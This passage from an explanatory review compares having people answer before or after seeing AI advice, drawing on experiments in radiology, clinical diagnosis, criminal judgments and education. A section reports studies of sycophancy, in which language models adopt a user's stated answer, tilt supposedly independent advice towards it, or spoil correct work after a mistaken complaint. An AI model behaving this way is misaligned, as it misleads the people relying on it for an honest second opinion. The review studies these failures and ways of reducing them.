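Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 were right before they saw the AI's rating and 32 were right afterwards. Only 10 finally agreed with the AI. The other 32 chose "medium", which the researchers counted as wrong. Some caution was reasonable, since the AI had been right in both previous cases. But the accounts of seven witnesses all contradicted its rating, and an unexplained rating from a system of unknown quality was weak evidence against them.

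The second experiment had 260 Spanish speakers from several countries and used nine cases, all with clear witness statements. The AI was wrong in three of them. People now gave their own judgment on a scale from 0 to 100, which could reveal smaller differences. When the AI was wrong and the witnesses pointed to innocence, people who had not yet seen its rating put the probability of guilt at 18 on average, compared with 28 for people who had. When the AI was wrong and the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. When the AI was right, the order made no clear difference.

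The advantage again disappeared when people could see the AI's rating as they decided. In the attempt-first group, 31% were right in all three cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 30% in the advice-first group. About a fifth of the attempt-first group and a quarter of the advice-first group accepted at least one wrong rating. Many people who had written down good judgments of their own still changed them after seeing the AI's rating.

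### Product summaries and clinical diagnosis

Two studies from 2026 extend the comparison to newer kinds of AI. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied Amazon's AI-generated summaries of customer reviews. They asked 278 Americans to consider buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and some garbage bags for a friend. Participants rated each product after reading its description, again after seeing either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and a third time after seeing the other. The researchers rewrote real summaries so that each product had a favourable and an unfavourable one.

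The summary moved people's attitudes by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, and by about 0.4 when it came after them. The order did not change how much the reviews influenced people. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, people sided more with the reviews.

Everyone rated the product before seeing any summary, so the experiment did not test answering first. The researchers varied whether people saw the underlying reviews before the AI's summary of them. They interpret the result as anchoring, but part of it may occur simply because a summary adds less for someone who has just read some reviews. No rating was right or wrong, so the experiment cannot show which order leads to better decisions.

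The study does show that people misjudge an AI's influence. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in only 16% of cases, but it changed their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28% of cases. People's ratings of an aid are therefore an unreliable measure of how much they depend on it, even though the radiologists' low ratings matched their behavior.

The other study, *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), is closer to hospital practice. Five junior specialists made a diagnosis and then reviewed an AI agent's suggestions, while others had the agent's help as they worked. Both arrangements made doctors much more accurate than they were without help, and the doctors who had the AI throughout did as well as those who answered first, or in some cases better. Some doctors who answered first abandoned a correct diagnosis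 for a wrong suggestion. With so few doctors, a small advantage for either order could have gone unnoticed. A 2026 trial made a larger comparison, with 70 clinicians, but its AI could respond to the doctor's own diagnosis.

### Time and half-hearted first answers

The two groups of veterinary radiologists averaged almost the same time per image, 189 and 191 seconds, although Fogliato and colleagues had expected the attempt-first group to be much slower. They suggest that the advice-first group may have considered the AI's output more carefully, while the attempt-first group often spent little time on it. Individual radiologists' averages ranged from just over a minute per image to more than six minutes. With that much variation and groups of 11 and 8, the true difference between the groups could be more than a minute, so the similar averages are poor evidence that answering first takes no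 extra time.

A person can also save time by giving a careless first answer, which would defeat the purpose of asking for it. In the 2021 experiment on re-arrests, Fogliato and colleagues found that people spent an average of 15 seconds on each case and a median of 10. Many took a long time to finish the survey, mostly because they took breaks. The researchers could not tell from accuracy who had been careful, since many people performed about equally well and few beat the model. A hospital would also struggle to tell a considered first answer from a quick guess.

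The design of a form can make this worse. On the radiologists' screen, every finding was marked absent by default, with a likelihood of 0%. About three quarters of the likelihood estimates stayed at 0%. Most findings were absent, so leaving the default was usually correct. But the record looked the same whether a radiologist had carefully ruled out a finding or never considered it. Many of the 10,560 provisional judgments may therefore have involved no deliberate commitment.

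None of these experiments measured how much effort people put into their first answers and whether that effort improved their final ones. In Green and Chen's experiment, first answers scored better than the answers of people who worked without the model, which suggests that first answers need not be careless. But participants earned more for good forecasts, and the practice they gained over 40 similar cases could hide some loss of effort.

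Time pressure probably matters too. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in computational pathology, which uses software to analyse tissue samples. On average, people gave the AI's advice a weight of about 0.5, and they moved towards it whether or not this improved their own assessment. They seemed to move further towards it under time pressure. The experiment did not compare answering first with seeing the advice first, so it doesn't show whether answering first would have helped. Forming an independent view may help people most when they are hurried, although they then have the least time to form a good one.

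### Where the gains and losses come from

| Task | Final accuracy: advice-first v attempt-first | When the AI was wrong | Time and ratings | Result of answering first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts about defendants | Score of 0.774 v 0.782 | Not separated | No comparison | Small gain |
| Forecasts about loans | Score of 0.802 v 0.813 | Not separated | No comparison | Small gain |
| Forecasts of re-arrest | Nearly identical | Not separated | About 10 to 15 seconds per case overall | Added step, no gain |
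| Ingredients in meals (three forcing designs combined) | 56% v 57% | 8% v 27% | Rated more complex | Gain and loss cancel out |
| Findings in dog X-rays | 91% v 90% | 62% v 66% on the clearest findings | Similar time, lower ratings | No clear change in accuracy |
| Guilt of defendants, three cases | Not measured | 34% v 43% | No comparison | No clear gain |
| Guilt of defendants, nine cases | Not measured | 30% v 31% right in all three | No comparison | No gain |
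| Clinical diagnosis | Similar, or better with advice first | Not separated | No comparison | No gain |

Answering first produced overall gains only in tasks where people began with little skill and judged 40 similar cases alongside a better model. It seems to have helped them partly by improving their own forecasts. Veterinary radiologists with years of experience had much less to learn from 40 images, and people who judged three criminal cases had little chance to learn.

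In the meal and X-ray experiments, people who answered first, or had to think first, did better when the AI was wrong and worse when it was right. The AI was usually right, so they gained little or nothing overall, as the break-even condition predicts.

In the second experiment on defendants, by contrast, most people could probably have judged the cases better than the AI did. The witnesses all agreed, and people's first answers were usually close to what the witnesses indicated. Resisting the AI should improve accuracy most under these conditions. But answering first did not make people resist it noticeably more, so having been right at first did not make their final decisions more accurate.

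## What happens when the AI sees the person's first answer?

The formula for the standard deviation stays the same whatever pupils write while trying to find it. Most of the AI aids described so far are similarly unaffected by the person's first answer. The tool for dog X-rays calculated its percentages from the image alone, so a radiologist's provisional "absent" could not change them. A chatbot, by contrast, bases its reply on everything in the conversation. If a doctor types in a case together with a diagnosis, the advice may lean towards that diagnosis. Researchers call it sycophancy when a language model agrees with its user at the expense of accuracy. Attempt-first designs are especially prone to this because they ensure the person has an answer to reveal.

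### Why agreement becomes weaker evidence

In the earlier example, the person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80% of the time. In 1,000 cases they agree 620 times, and they are both right in 560 of those. An answer they agree on is therefore right 90% of the time, so the person has good reason to feel more confident in it.

Now suppose the AI sees the person's answer first and adopts it in half the cases where it would have disagreed, whether or not the person is right. Of the 380 disagreements, 190 become agreements, and the person is wrong in 120 of those 190. The two now agree 810 times, but only 78% of those answers are right.

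| How often the AI gives way | Agreements per 1,000 cases | Share of agreements that are right | Mistakes by the person that the AI contradicts | Final accuracy if H = 0.34 and F = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 620 | 90% | 240 | 75% |
| In half of disagreements | 810 | 78% | 120 | 73% |
| Always | 1,000 | 70% | 0 | 70% |

The last column uses the typical rates at which people adopt right and wrong opposing advice. Accuracy falls only slightly because people ignore most corrections anyway. Their confidence may be distorted more. Someone who does not know that the AI defers to their first answer will treat its agreement as 90% reliable when it is 78% reliable.

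This can happen even if everything the AI tells the person is true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) considers a person who tells a chatbot their hypothesis and gets back examples chosen to fit it. If the person assumes these are a fair sample and updates their beliefs by the rules of probability, they become more confident in the hypothesis whether or not it is right. Across many such people, the share who favour each hypothesis stays the same on average, so the group gets no closer to the truth.

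Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people, who had to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. Everyone started with 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but 2-4-6 also fits narrower guesses, such as "increases by two". In each of three rounds, people told a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 their guess and their confidence in it, and then saw another set. When the chatbot had no instructions about which sets to choose, 5.9% of people found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5 points out of 100. When the sets came from a prepared list of random even numbers, which took no account of the guess, 29.5% found it, and confidence fell by 57 points. More people in the second group left before giving a final confidence rating, so the confidence figures are less certain than the discovery rates.

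### A trial with 70 clinicians

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with an AI that could see the clinician's answer. In the trial, 39 residents and 31 senior doctors in the United States, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Doctors who did not know which group an answer came from graded it on a 19-point scale.

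The AI was a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. It listed five diagnoses and seven next steps, and could then compare its analysis with the clinician's and comment on the differences. In the AI-first group, 27 clinicians pasted in the case and read the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the AI-second group, 43 clinicians first answered with conventional resources, such as medical databases and Google. They then pasted the case and their answers into the chat, read the reply, and revised or kept their answers.

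Clinicians scored an average of 85% with the AI first and 82% with the AI second. Both scores were clearly better than the 75% average with conventional resources alone. The trial had no separate group without AI, so the 75% comes from the AI-second group's first answers. The three-point difference between the two orders could have been due to chance, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of AI second to 7.6 in favour of AI first. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a ten-point difference, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

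Thirty of the AI's own analyses had a mean score of 87% and a median of 89.5%. Neither group of clinicians did better than the AI alone.

On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for a patient's care, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.1 to 16. This was one of several secondary comparisons in a trial that the researchers describe as exploratory, so it needs repeating. The AI-second group did use the advice. After they read it, their scores on these parts rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, whereas the veterinary radiologists changed almost none of their judgments.

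Clinicians took an average of 631 seconds per case with the AI first and 688 with the AI second, a difference that chance could explain. Six clinicians in the AI-second group departed from the procedure in at least one case, for example by pasting in the case without their answers. When Everett and colleagues left those six out in a later analysis, the AI-second average rose to 723 seconds and the difference became statistically significant.

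The trial's facilitator noticed that the AI's supposedly independent analyses seemed to follow the clinicians' answers. The researchers checked this after the trial, using 29 encounters from each group, drawn from two of the six cases. They compared the AI's output in both groups with answers that AI-second clinicians had given before using it. The AI's list included all three of a clinician's diagnoses in 48% of encounters when it had seen the clinician's answers and in 3% when it had not. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

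A gap of 14 encounters to one is hard to attribute to chance, even in such a small sample. But because the AI listed five diagnoses, it could include all three of the clinician's and still add others or rank them differently. The check did not measure whether the overlap made the advice worse.

The AI-first group made better final decisions, but the trial cannot establish whether more independent advice was the reason. Clinicians in the AI-second group had already committed to an answer, and the AI had also seen it. Their lower scores could reflect reluctance to change their answers, advice that leaned towards those answers, or both. To separate these causes, a trial would need a third group that answered first but kept its answers from the AI.

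### People who think first reveal more

Outside a trial, people choose what to tell an adviser, and they often include their own answer. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), in *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice*, found that people asking for a number included their own estimate 20% to 50% of the time. People who wanted to make a good impression did this more often, and succeeded, while those trying not to influence the adviser did it less often.

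Showing the adviser the asker's figure also reduces the benefit of averaging their two opinions, because the adviser's errors become more like the asker's. For two equally accurate people, averaging cuts the typical error by 29% if their errors are independent, but by only 13% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

In two experiments with 2,109 people, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *What's Accessible Is Expressible*, found that those who had engaged more deeply with a decision were more likely to reveal their view when they asked for advice. They argue that thinking about a question brings one's own conclusion to mind, which makes it easy to mention. Advice to "think for yourself before asking the AI" may therefore lead people to reveal their view, which makes the AI less useful. A conclusion already in mind is as easy to type to a chatbot as to mention to a colleague, though people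 may care less about impressing the chatbot.

Doctors who use chatbots informally often form their own view first. German trainees in general practice, interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, typically came up with their own ideas about a case and then used a language model to check or challenge them. To get a real check, they have to ask a question that doesn't reveal their view, such as "What could explain these symptoms?" rather than "Could this be pneumonia?"

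### How often language models give way

Recent models differ greatly in how readily they adopt a user's answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models multiple-choice questions and added a sentence such as "I believe the answer is B". The model had been right on half the questions, where the user suggested a wrong answer, and wrong on the other half, where the user suggested the right one. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 78%.

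The model that gave way less was also harder to correct. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, Opus 5 adopted it 27% of the time and Sonnet 5 98%. Similarly, instructions against sycophancy made models less likely to follow the user, but also less likely to follow the trustworthy source.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that models are not simply trying to please the user. In a further test, they told models that only an independent grader would see their response. The models still moved towards the user's wrong answer about as much as they did when the user would see the response. On this account, models give the user's answer too much weight as evidence.

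That resembles Collins's defence of people who follow AI advice, and a specialist's diagnosis is evidence. But even if an AI giving a second opinion weighted the diagnosis correctly, its advice would already include the specialist's view, so the specialist would count that view twice when combining the advice with their own judgment.

A wrong suggestion in the prompt can make chatbots much less accurate at medical diagnosis. Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026), in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, tested five chatbots on 200 cases in the spring of 2026. On average, the chatbots diagnosed 58.8% of cases correctly without a hint, and 35.5% when the prompt mentioned that a specialist favoured a particular wrong diagnosis. Their stated confidence fell much less, from 90% to 77%, and with the specialist's view in the prompt it was no higher for right answers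 than for wrong ones, so a user could not have used it to spot the mistakes. These figures exaggerate the everyday risk, because the specialist in the prompt was always wrong and the prompt did not present the diagnosis as the user's own.

Reasons make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), models performed 34% worse when the user's wrong answer came with an argument from another model that had made the same mistake. With two other kinds of justification, performance fell by 11% and 7%. The clinicians in Everett and colleagues' trial had to give evidence for each diagnosis, so they were also giving the AI arguments as well as answers.

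A model that defers to the user tends to repeat the user's mistake. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* reports simulated consultations in which patients proposed a wrong diagnosis. Depending on the model, 47% to 81% of the model's errors matched the patient's, compared with 33% expected by chance. All six models were older, and the more capable ones lost less accuracy. Still, repeating the user's mistake is the worst kind of error for a second opinion, because the person sees agreement and has no reason to reconsider.

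### Getting the advice before the model sees the answer

To keep the person's first answer from influencing the advice, the software can send the case to the model and save the reply before the person answers. The person then records an answer and sees the saved advice, so this is still an attempt-first design.

Telling the model to ignore the person's answer is not an adequate substitute for hiding it. Everett and colleagues had instructed their AI to complete its own analysis before considering the clinician's, but the clinician's analysis was already in the conversation. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) asked two models to settle 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about cleaning. The models always read both sides, and only the labels showed which side was the user's. Both models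 favoured the user on average. Asking GPT-4.1 to ignore which side was the user's reduced the bias without removing it, and telling it not to be sycophantic made it favour the other side.

Christian and Mazor then gave each model the verdict of a fresh copy of itself, which had only labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q" for the parties. This worked better than any of the instructions, but GPT-4.1 still accepted the copy's verdict more often when it favoured the user (83% of the time) than when it did not (76%). A decision aid should show people the fresh copy's answer directly, because a model that has been given their view may change that answer.

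Timing also matters when the model responds to the person afterwards. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, had five of Google's Gemini models review finished reports and calculations after a simulated user complained about them. When the work was good and the complaint mistaken, the models spoiled the work in 55% of trials. This fell to 12% when, before reading the complaint, they recorded their main claims and their confidence in each, and had a rule for using that record. Writing the same record after reading the complaint reduced it only to 45%. Models with the early record still fixed 23 of 25 faulty pieces of work, compared with 24 without it. Bui's method is in effect an attempt-first design for the AI, and it seems to have protected good work without making the models much less likely to fix faulty work.

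None of these tests measured whether people decide better when the software hides their answer from the model. The closest evidence comes from Batista and Griffiths's number game, in which people found the rule five times as often when the examples did not depend on their guess. But those examples came from a fixed list, and choosing a diagnosis is very different from finding a number rule.

Hiding the person's answer from the AI may also hide useful information. A doctor may suspect a serious infection because of how ill the patient looks, which the written case does not mention. The doctor can add that observation to the case and leave out the diagnosis. The chatbot may still change its advice if people argue with it afterwards, as Shapira and colleagues found that models also changed their answers when a user challenged them in a later message. The original advice should therefore stay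 on the screen during any discussion.

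## Is answering first worth it when the aim is skill?

A hospital may accept slightly less accurate or slower decisions today if its doctors get better at reading X-rays, or at least do not get worse. Schools make the same trade-off when they let pupils struggle, so the comparison with education should work best when a decision aid is also meant to build or protect skill.

### Performance now and learning that lasts

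Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well someone does during practice, from learning, which is a lasting change in what they know or can do. Soderstrom and Bjork reviewed research on this distinction in *Learning Versus Performance* (2015). Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) quotes their view that education should give learners knowledge or skills that are "both durable and flexible", meaning that learners still have them after a delay and can use them on problems they have not seen before.

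Help can raise performance without producing any learning. A pupil who copies every answer gets full marks in practice but may do badly in the exam. Harder practice can lower performance but improve learning, because people make more mistakes but have to recall and use what they know, as they will when the help is gone. To measure learning, researchers therefore have to take the help away, and preferably wait a while before testing.

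*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bastani and colleagues gave some of about 1,000 high-school students unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. These students did 48% better on the practice problems than students without access, but 17% worse in an exam that everyone took unaided.

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports a similar gap in a board game. People with an AI assistant finished with an average of 27 of the 64 discs, compared with 22 for people without one. The advantage was no longer reliable when they played unaided, and those who did best with the AI tended to do worst without it.

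### Learning from advice on earlier problems

Judge-advisor experiments usually measure whether advice improves the answer to the current problem. In *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025) asked whether advice also improves the estimates people make on later problems before seeing any advice on them.

In the first experiment, 189 students estimated flight distances between European capitals. They made 10 estimates without advice and then 20 more. For the last 20, one group got advice from the same earlier participant each time, another from a different one each time, and a third got none. The advisers' estimates were off by 43% of the true distance on average, compared with 64% for the students at the start, so most students had something to learn.

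The second experiment had 132 students estimate the weight of objects such as a hammer or an umbrella, which they could see but not lift. Each student's adviser was the best, the middle or the worst of 61 earlier participants, and the students knew which. The third experiment had 160 students estimate distances again, with the best or the worst of 76 earlier participants as their adviser. Only half of these students knew their adviser's rank.

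| Adviser | Average error of first estimates before any advice | Average error of first estimates on later problems |
|---|---|---|
| Distances: none | 65% | 70% |
| Distances: same person each time | 60% | 49% |
| Distances: different person each time | 66% | 46% |
| Weights: none | – | 199% |
| Weights: worst of 61 | – | 235% |
| Weights: middle of 61 | – | 120% |
| Weights: best of 61 | – | 84% |
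| Distances: best of 76, rank known | 68% | 32% |
| Distances: best of 76, rank unknown | 56% | 37% |
| Distances: worst of 76, rank known | 63% | 66% |
| Distances: worst of 76, rank unknown | 58% | 67% |

Reasonably good advice made people's later first estimates much more accurate. The worst advisers did no clear harm, and in the third experiment, knowing their adviser's rank made no clear difference to students. People can apparently spot very bad advice for themselves. But the worst adviser's weight estimates were off by 523% on average, and Schultze and colleagues warn that poor but plausible advice might teach people bad habits. An AI's mistakes are more likely to be plausible.

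The learning was also fairly narrow. Further analysis showed that students mainly improved their sense of scale and hardly got better at telling which distances were longer than others. A student whose guesses were always longer than the adviser's, for example, could lower all their later guesses. A radiologist might similarly learn from an AI to mark fewer findings overall without getting better at telling a real finding from a harmless shadow.

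In all three experiments, most of the benefit of good advice came from this learning. In the first, students with advice finished with an average error 28 percentage points lower than students without it. Only five of those points came from moving towards the advice on the current problem. The averages make the typical gain look larger than it was, because a few students started with very large errors. In that experiment, 64% of students with advice improved, but so did 55% of those without. The result was clearer in the third experiment, where 84% improved after advice from the best adviser and 55% after advice from the worst.

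This affects how to interpret egocentric discounting, because someone who has already adjusted to an adviser's general tendency has less reason to move towards each new piece of advice. A low weight of advice late in a series therefore does not show that the person has ignored the adviser.

Every student in these experiments answered first, so the results cannot show whether they would have learned less if they had seen the advice first. Green and Chen's experiment on defendants and loans cannot show this either. Schultze and colleagues also did not test whether the improvement lasted beyond the session, although they expect it to.

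### Trying a problem before the AI explains it

The best evidence for answering first comes from mathematics practice. In *Math Education with Large Language Models*, Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) had some of their 1,200 participants try each practice problem before seeing the correct answer, while others saw the answer first. They also varied the help. Some participants saw only the answer, while others also got an explanation from GPT-4, either in its standard form or with instructions to act like a human tutor. Everyone then took a test on similar problems without help.

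*LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models in academic work, gives the approximate scores.

| Help during practice | Practice score: answer first v trying first | Unaided test: answer first v trying first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 85–90% v 30–35% | 50–52% v 52–55% |
| Answer and standard explanation | 85–90% v 35–40% | 50–55% v 65–70% |
| Answer and tutor-style explanation | 85–90% v 35–40% | 55–60% v 65–70% |

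With the standard explanation, people who tried first scored about 50 points lower in practice and about 15 points higher on the test. Advocates of answering first have this pattern in mind, and anyone judging by the practice scores would have chosen the order that led to lower test scores. The low practice scores also overstate what a hospital would lose, because an attempt-first decision aid lets people revise their first answers before giving final ones.

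Trying first barely improved people's test scores when they then saw only the correct answer, but it seems to have helped when an explanation followed. A red triangle beside a finding on an X-ray is much closer to an answer alone than to an explanation, so a decision aid that marks findings this way may give people little to learn from, whether they judge before or after seeing the mark.

All of the answers in this experiment were correct. In a second experiment, Kumar and colleagues used explanations with arithmetic errors that led to wrong answers. People learned less from these than from correct explanations, but more than from seeing the correct answer alone. A pupil can learn a useful method from a flawed explanation without keeping its wrong answer, but a doctor who adopts a wrong diagnosis can harm the patient, however good the reasoning behind it.

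Akgun and Toker (2025), in *Struggle First, Prompt Later*, found an even larger benefit in a university statistics course. The students knew how to run a simple chi-square test, which compares observed counts with expected ones. They had to use a harder version to check whether the strength of employees' passwords varied between departments. Half could ask ChatGPT straight away, while the other half first had to answer questions about the method unaided. On a multiple-choice test about a new scenario, the students who had tried first averaged 92% and the others 79%, although the two groups had done equally well on an earlier test.

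That difference is too large to put down to chance, even with only 60 students, but other things may have contributed. Akgun and Toker excluded students who left the early questions unanswered, which could have removed less diligent students from only one group. The early questions also indicated what to look for in ChatGPT's replies. The description of the method doesn't mention checking that those replies were right or banning AI during the final test, so the result is weaker evidence about unaided skill than Kumar and colleagues' experiment.

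Results from programming are less encouraging. In *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried several ways of making students think about code an AI had written for them. In one, students had to work out what each step should do before seeing the corresponding line. The researchers assumed the AI's code was correct, and later tested students on similar tasks without AI.

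In the first study, with 82 students split among eight designs, those who had to think before seeing each line scored 58 on average, and those who got the code at once scored 32. With only about ten students per design, chance could explain the gap. In the second study, 42 students tried an improved version and two other designs. They scored 55 after thinking first, 58 after getting the code at once, and 64 after getting the code and then having to predict what it would do at each step. Chance could explain these differences too. Thinking first took 14 minutes per task instead of eight.

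Thinking first did seem to help students judge their own ability. When they thought first, their confidence that they could write similar code alone was slightly more closely related to how well they later did. The relationship was weak, but knowing one's limits matters to anyone deciding when to trust an AI.

### Learning from a decision aid

Kumar and colleagues' participants were there to practise, whereas a doctor using a decision aid is there to treat patients and learns, if at all, along the way. Gajos and Mamykina tested this incidental learning in 2022 with a simulated AI called the Meal Assistant. People saw two meals and chose the one with more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, such as avocados being high in fat. Each fact came up three times, and people answered first without help, then with one of the designs, and finally without help.

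Gajos and Mamykina measured gains as a share of the possible improvement. For example, someone who went from 60% to 76% right gained 16 of the 40 available points, or 0.4. Each of their experiments compared one AI design with two kinds of feedback without AI. In both kinds, people answered and then learned whether they were right, and one kind also included an explanation.

| AI design | Gain while the AI helped | Later gain without help | Later gain after "right" or "wrong" only | Later gain after feedback with explanation |
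|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice-first, with explanation (251 people) | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Attempt-first, with explanation (268 people) | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation without a recommendation (221 people) | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

People who answered first and then saw the AI's advice made better decisions, but learned no more than people who were told only "right" or "wrong". People who instead received the same explanation as feedback on their own answer learned a lot. The advice and feedback groups both answered first, so answering first was not enough on its own.

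The Meal Assistant was always right, but Gajos and Mamykina had told people that it was right "most of the time but not always". This may be why they learned less than people given explained feedback. A person who reads "avocados are a significant source of fat" as a correction has a reason to remember it, whereas someone who reads it as an argument for the AI's choice may just accept or reject the choice. The explained feedback also did not come from an AI, and it told people outright whether they had been right. The experiment cannot separate these causes, but it shows that the benefit of attempting an answer can easily disappear when a lesson becomes a decision aid.

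People learned more when the AI gave the explanation and left them to draw the conclusion. Gajos and Mamykina repeated that result with another 270 people. All the tests took place within minutes and concerned everyday food choices, so they provide little evidence about what a specialist would remember a month later.

Medical students can learn from an AI's recommendations without answering first. *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments at a teaching hospital in China. The students, who had no experience of reading scans, judged whether growths in 30 chest scans were cancerous. Tissue samples or three years of follow-up had established the correct answers. The AI gave a probability of cancer, usually along with the features of the growth, and was right on 83% of the scans.

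In one of the experiments, 240 students judged the last 15 scans without AI. Those who had never seen its output were right 78% of the time, compared with 82% for those who had only seen its probabilities during a 25-minute training session and 88% for those who had used it for the first 15 scans. Because the test was unaided, the students who had seen the AI's output had learned something useful from advice that was sometimes wrong. He and colleagues did not test having students answer before seeing the AI's output, which might have taught them more or made no difference.

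The other experiment, with 336 students, suggests that early experience of an AI can also improve how people use it later. When the AI was right, students who had seen its output in training went against its prediction in 16% of cases, compared with 23% for students who had trained without it. When it was wrong, the two groups went against it about equally often, in 65% of cases for those who had trained with it and 67% for those who had not. The training therefore made students more willing to accept good advice without clearly making them more willing to accept bad advice, which is useful when the AI is better than its users.

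Students who had the AI in training but not afterwards were right in 71% of cases, compared with 68% for those who never had it. They raised fewer false alarms but seem to have missed slightly more cancers, although chance could explain the difference in missed cancers. A hospital that wants to protect skill has to decide whether it means skill at avoiding false alarms or at finding cancers.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that a general-purpose chatbot can help people learn too. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who were free to use AI scored 63.5% on an unaided test immediately afterwards, compared with 56.3% for the others. A week later, the scores were 53.9% and 50.0%. The students with AI did not have to make an attempt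 before using it and had no guarantee that its answers were right.

Most of the students who used the AI asked it to explain things. The few who mainly had it write for them handed in better essays that day, but the advantage was gone a week later. Students chose how to use the AI, so differences between them may explain part of this. Still, making people answer first may matter less than making sure they do some of the thinking at some point.

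### Do professionals lose skill when they use AI?

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI to point out such growths. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before and after the AI was introduced. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28% to 22%.

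A fall of that size would matter to patients, but the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use the AI. The patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built over years. Doctors might also have become less attentive when they knew the AI was off. That would be a change of habit, perhaps easier to reverse than a loss of ability.

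Results in other professions are mixed. According to Contractor and Reyes, Autor and colleagues found in 2026 that senior patent lawyers wrote better unaided after working with an AI drafting assistant, while junior lawyers did not. Shen and Tamkin, also in 2026, found that software developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a later test without it. Perhaps experts can compare the AI's work with what they already know, while learners let it replace the practice they need.

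Experiments with the general public differ in a similar way:

- *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 354 people solved problems with fractions. Some had an AI that would simply give them the answer, until the researchers removed it without warning after 12 problems. These people then solved fewer problems alone and gave up more readily than people who had never had it.
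- In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked an AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.4 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.9 for people who had not asked. But people decided for themselves whether to ask, and those who struggled may have asked more.
- *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found no clear harm from access to a chatbot alone, with unaided scores of 62% for people who had it and 65% for those who did not. Feedback that prompted people to reflect on their own thinking roughly halved the odds that they would hand a question over to the chatbot, and it raised their later unaided scores.

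None of these studies compared people who had to answer before seeing the AI's advice with people who saw the advice first, so they cannot show that answering first prevents skill loss. It is reasonable to hope that it does, because a person who must record a diagnosis for every case at least keeps practising. Some of the melanoma specialists mentioned earlier already work this way to protect their skills. But rushing the first answer is poor practice, and people learn little even from careful answers if they never find out whether they were right.

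Answering first would also be hard in colonoscopy. The AI marks growths on live video while the doctor moves the camera, so there is no natural moment to record a first answer. The doctor would have to inspect each stretch of bowel without the marks and then again with them.

### Weighing accuracy today against skill later

To be worthwhile, answering first would have to protect enough skill to make up for any accuracy it loses. Suppose again that doctors working alone are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%. When they see its advice first, they adopt 42% of its right opposing advice and 20% of its wrong opposing advice. By the accuracy formula, they make 773 right decisions in 1,000. If answering first lowers the 42% to 34% and leaves the 20% unchanged, they make 754 right decisions, which lowers accuracy by about two percentage points.

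Now suppose that after a year, the doctors who see advice first have slipped to 64% when working alone, while those who answer first are still at 70%. If lost skill matters only when the AI is unavailable, the hospital can compare the two effects directly:

break-even share of cases without the AI = accuracy given up ÷ (accuracy given up + skill kept)

If answering first lowers accuracy by two percentage points when the AI is available and preserves six points when it isn't, the AI would have to be unavailable in a quarter of all cases for the gains to match the losses. If it were unavailable in only 50 of 1,000 cases, the doctors' better skill would prevent three wrong decisions, but answering first would lead to about 19 more in the other 950.

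| Accuracy given up with the AI | Break-even if 2 points of skill are kept | Break-even if 6 points are kept | Break-even if 10 points are kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 33% of cases without AI | 14% | 9% |
| 2 points | 50% | 25% | 17% |
| 4 points | 67% | 40% | 29% |

Few hospitals would keep an AI that was unavailable so often. By this calculation, protecting skill for emergencies rarely justifies making every decision a little worse.

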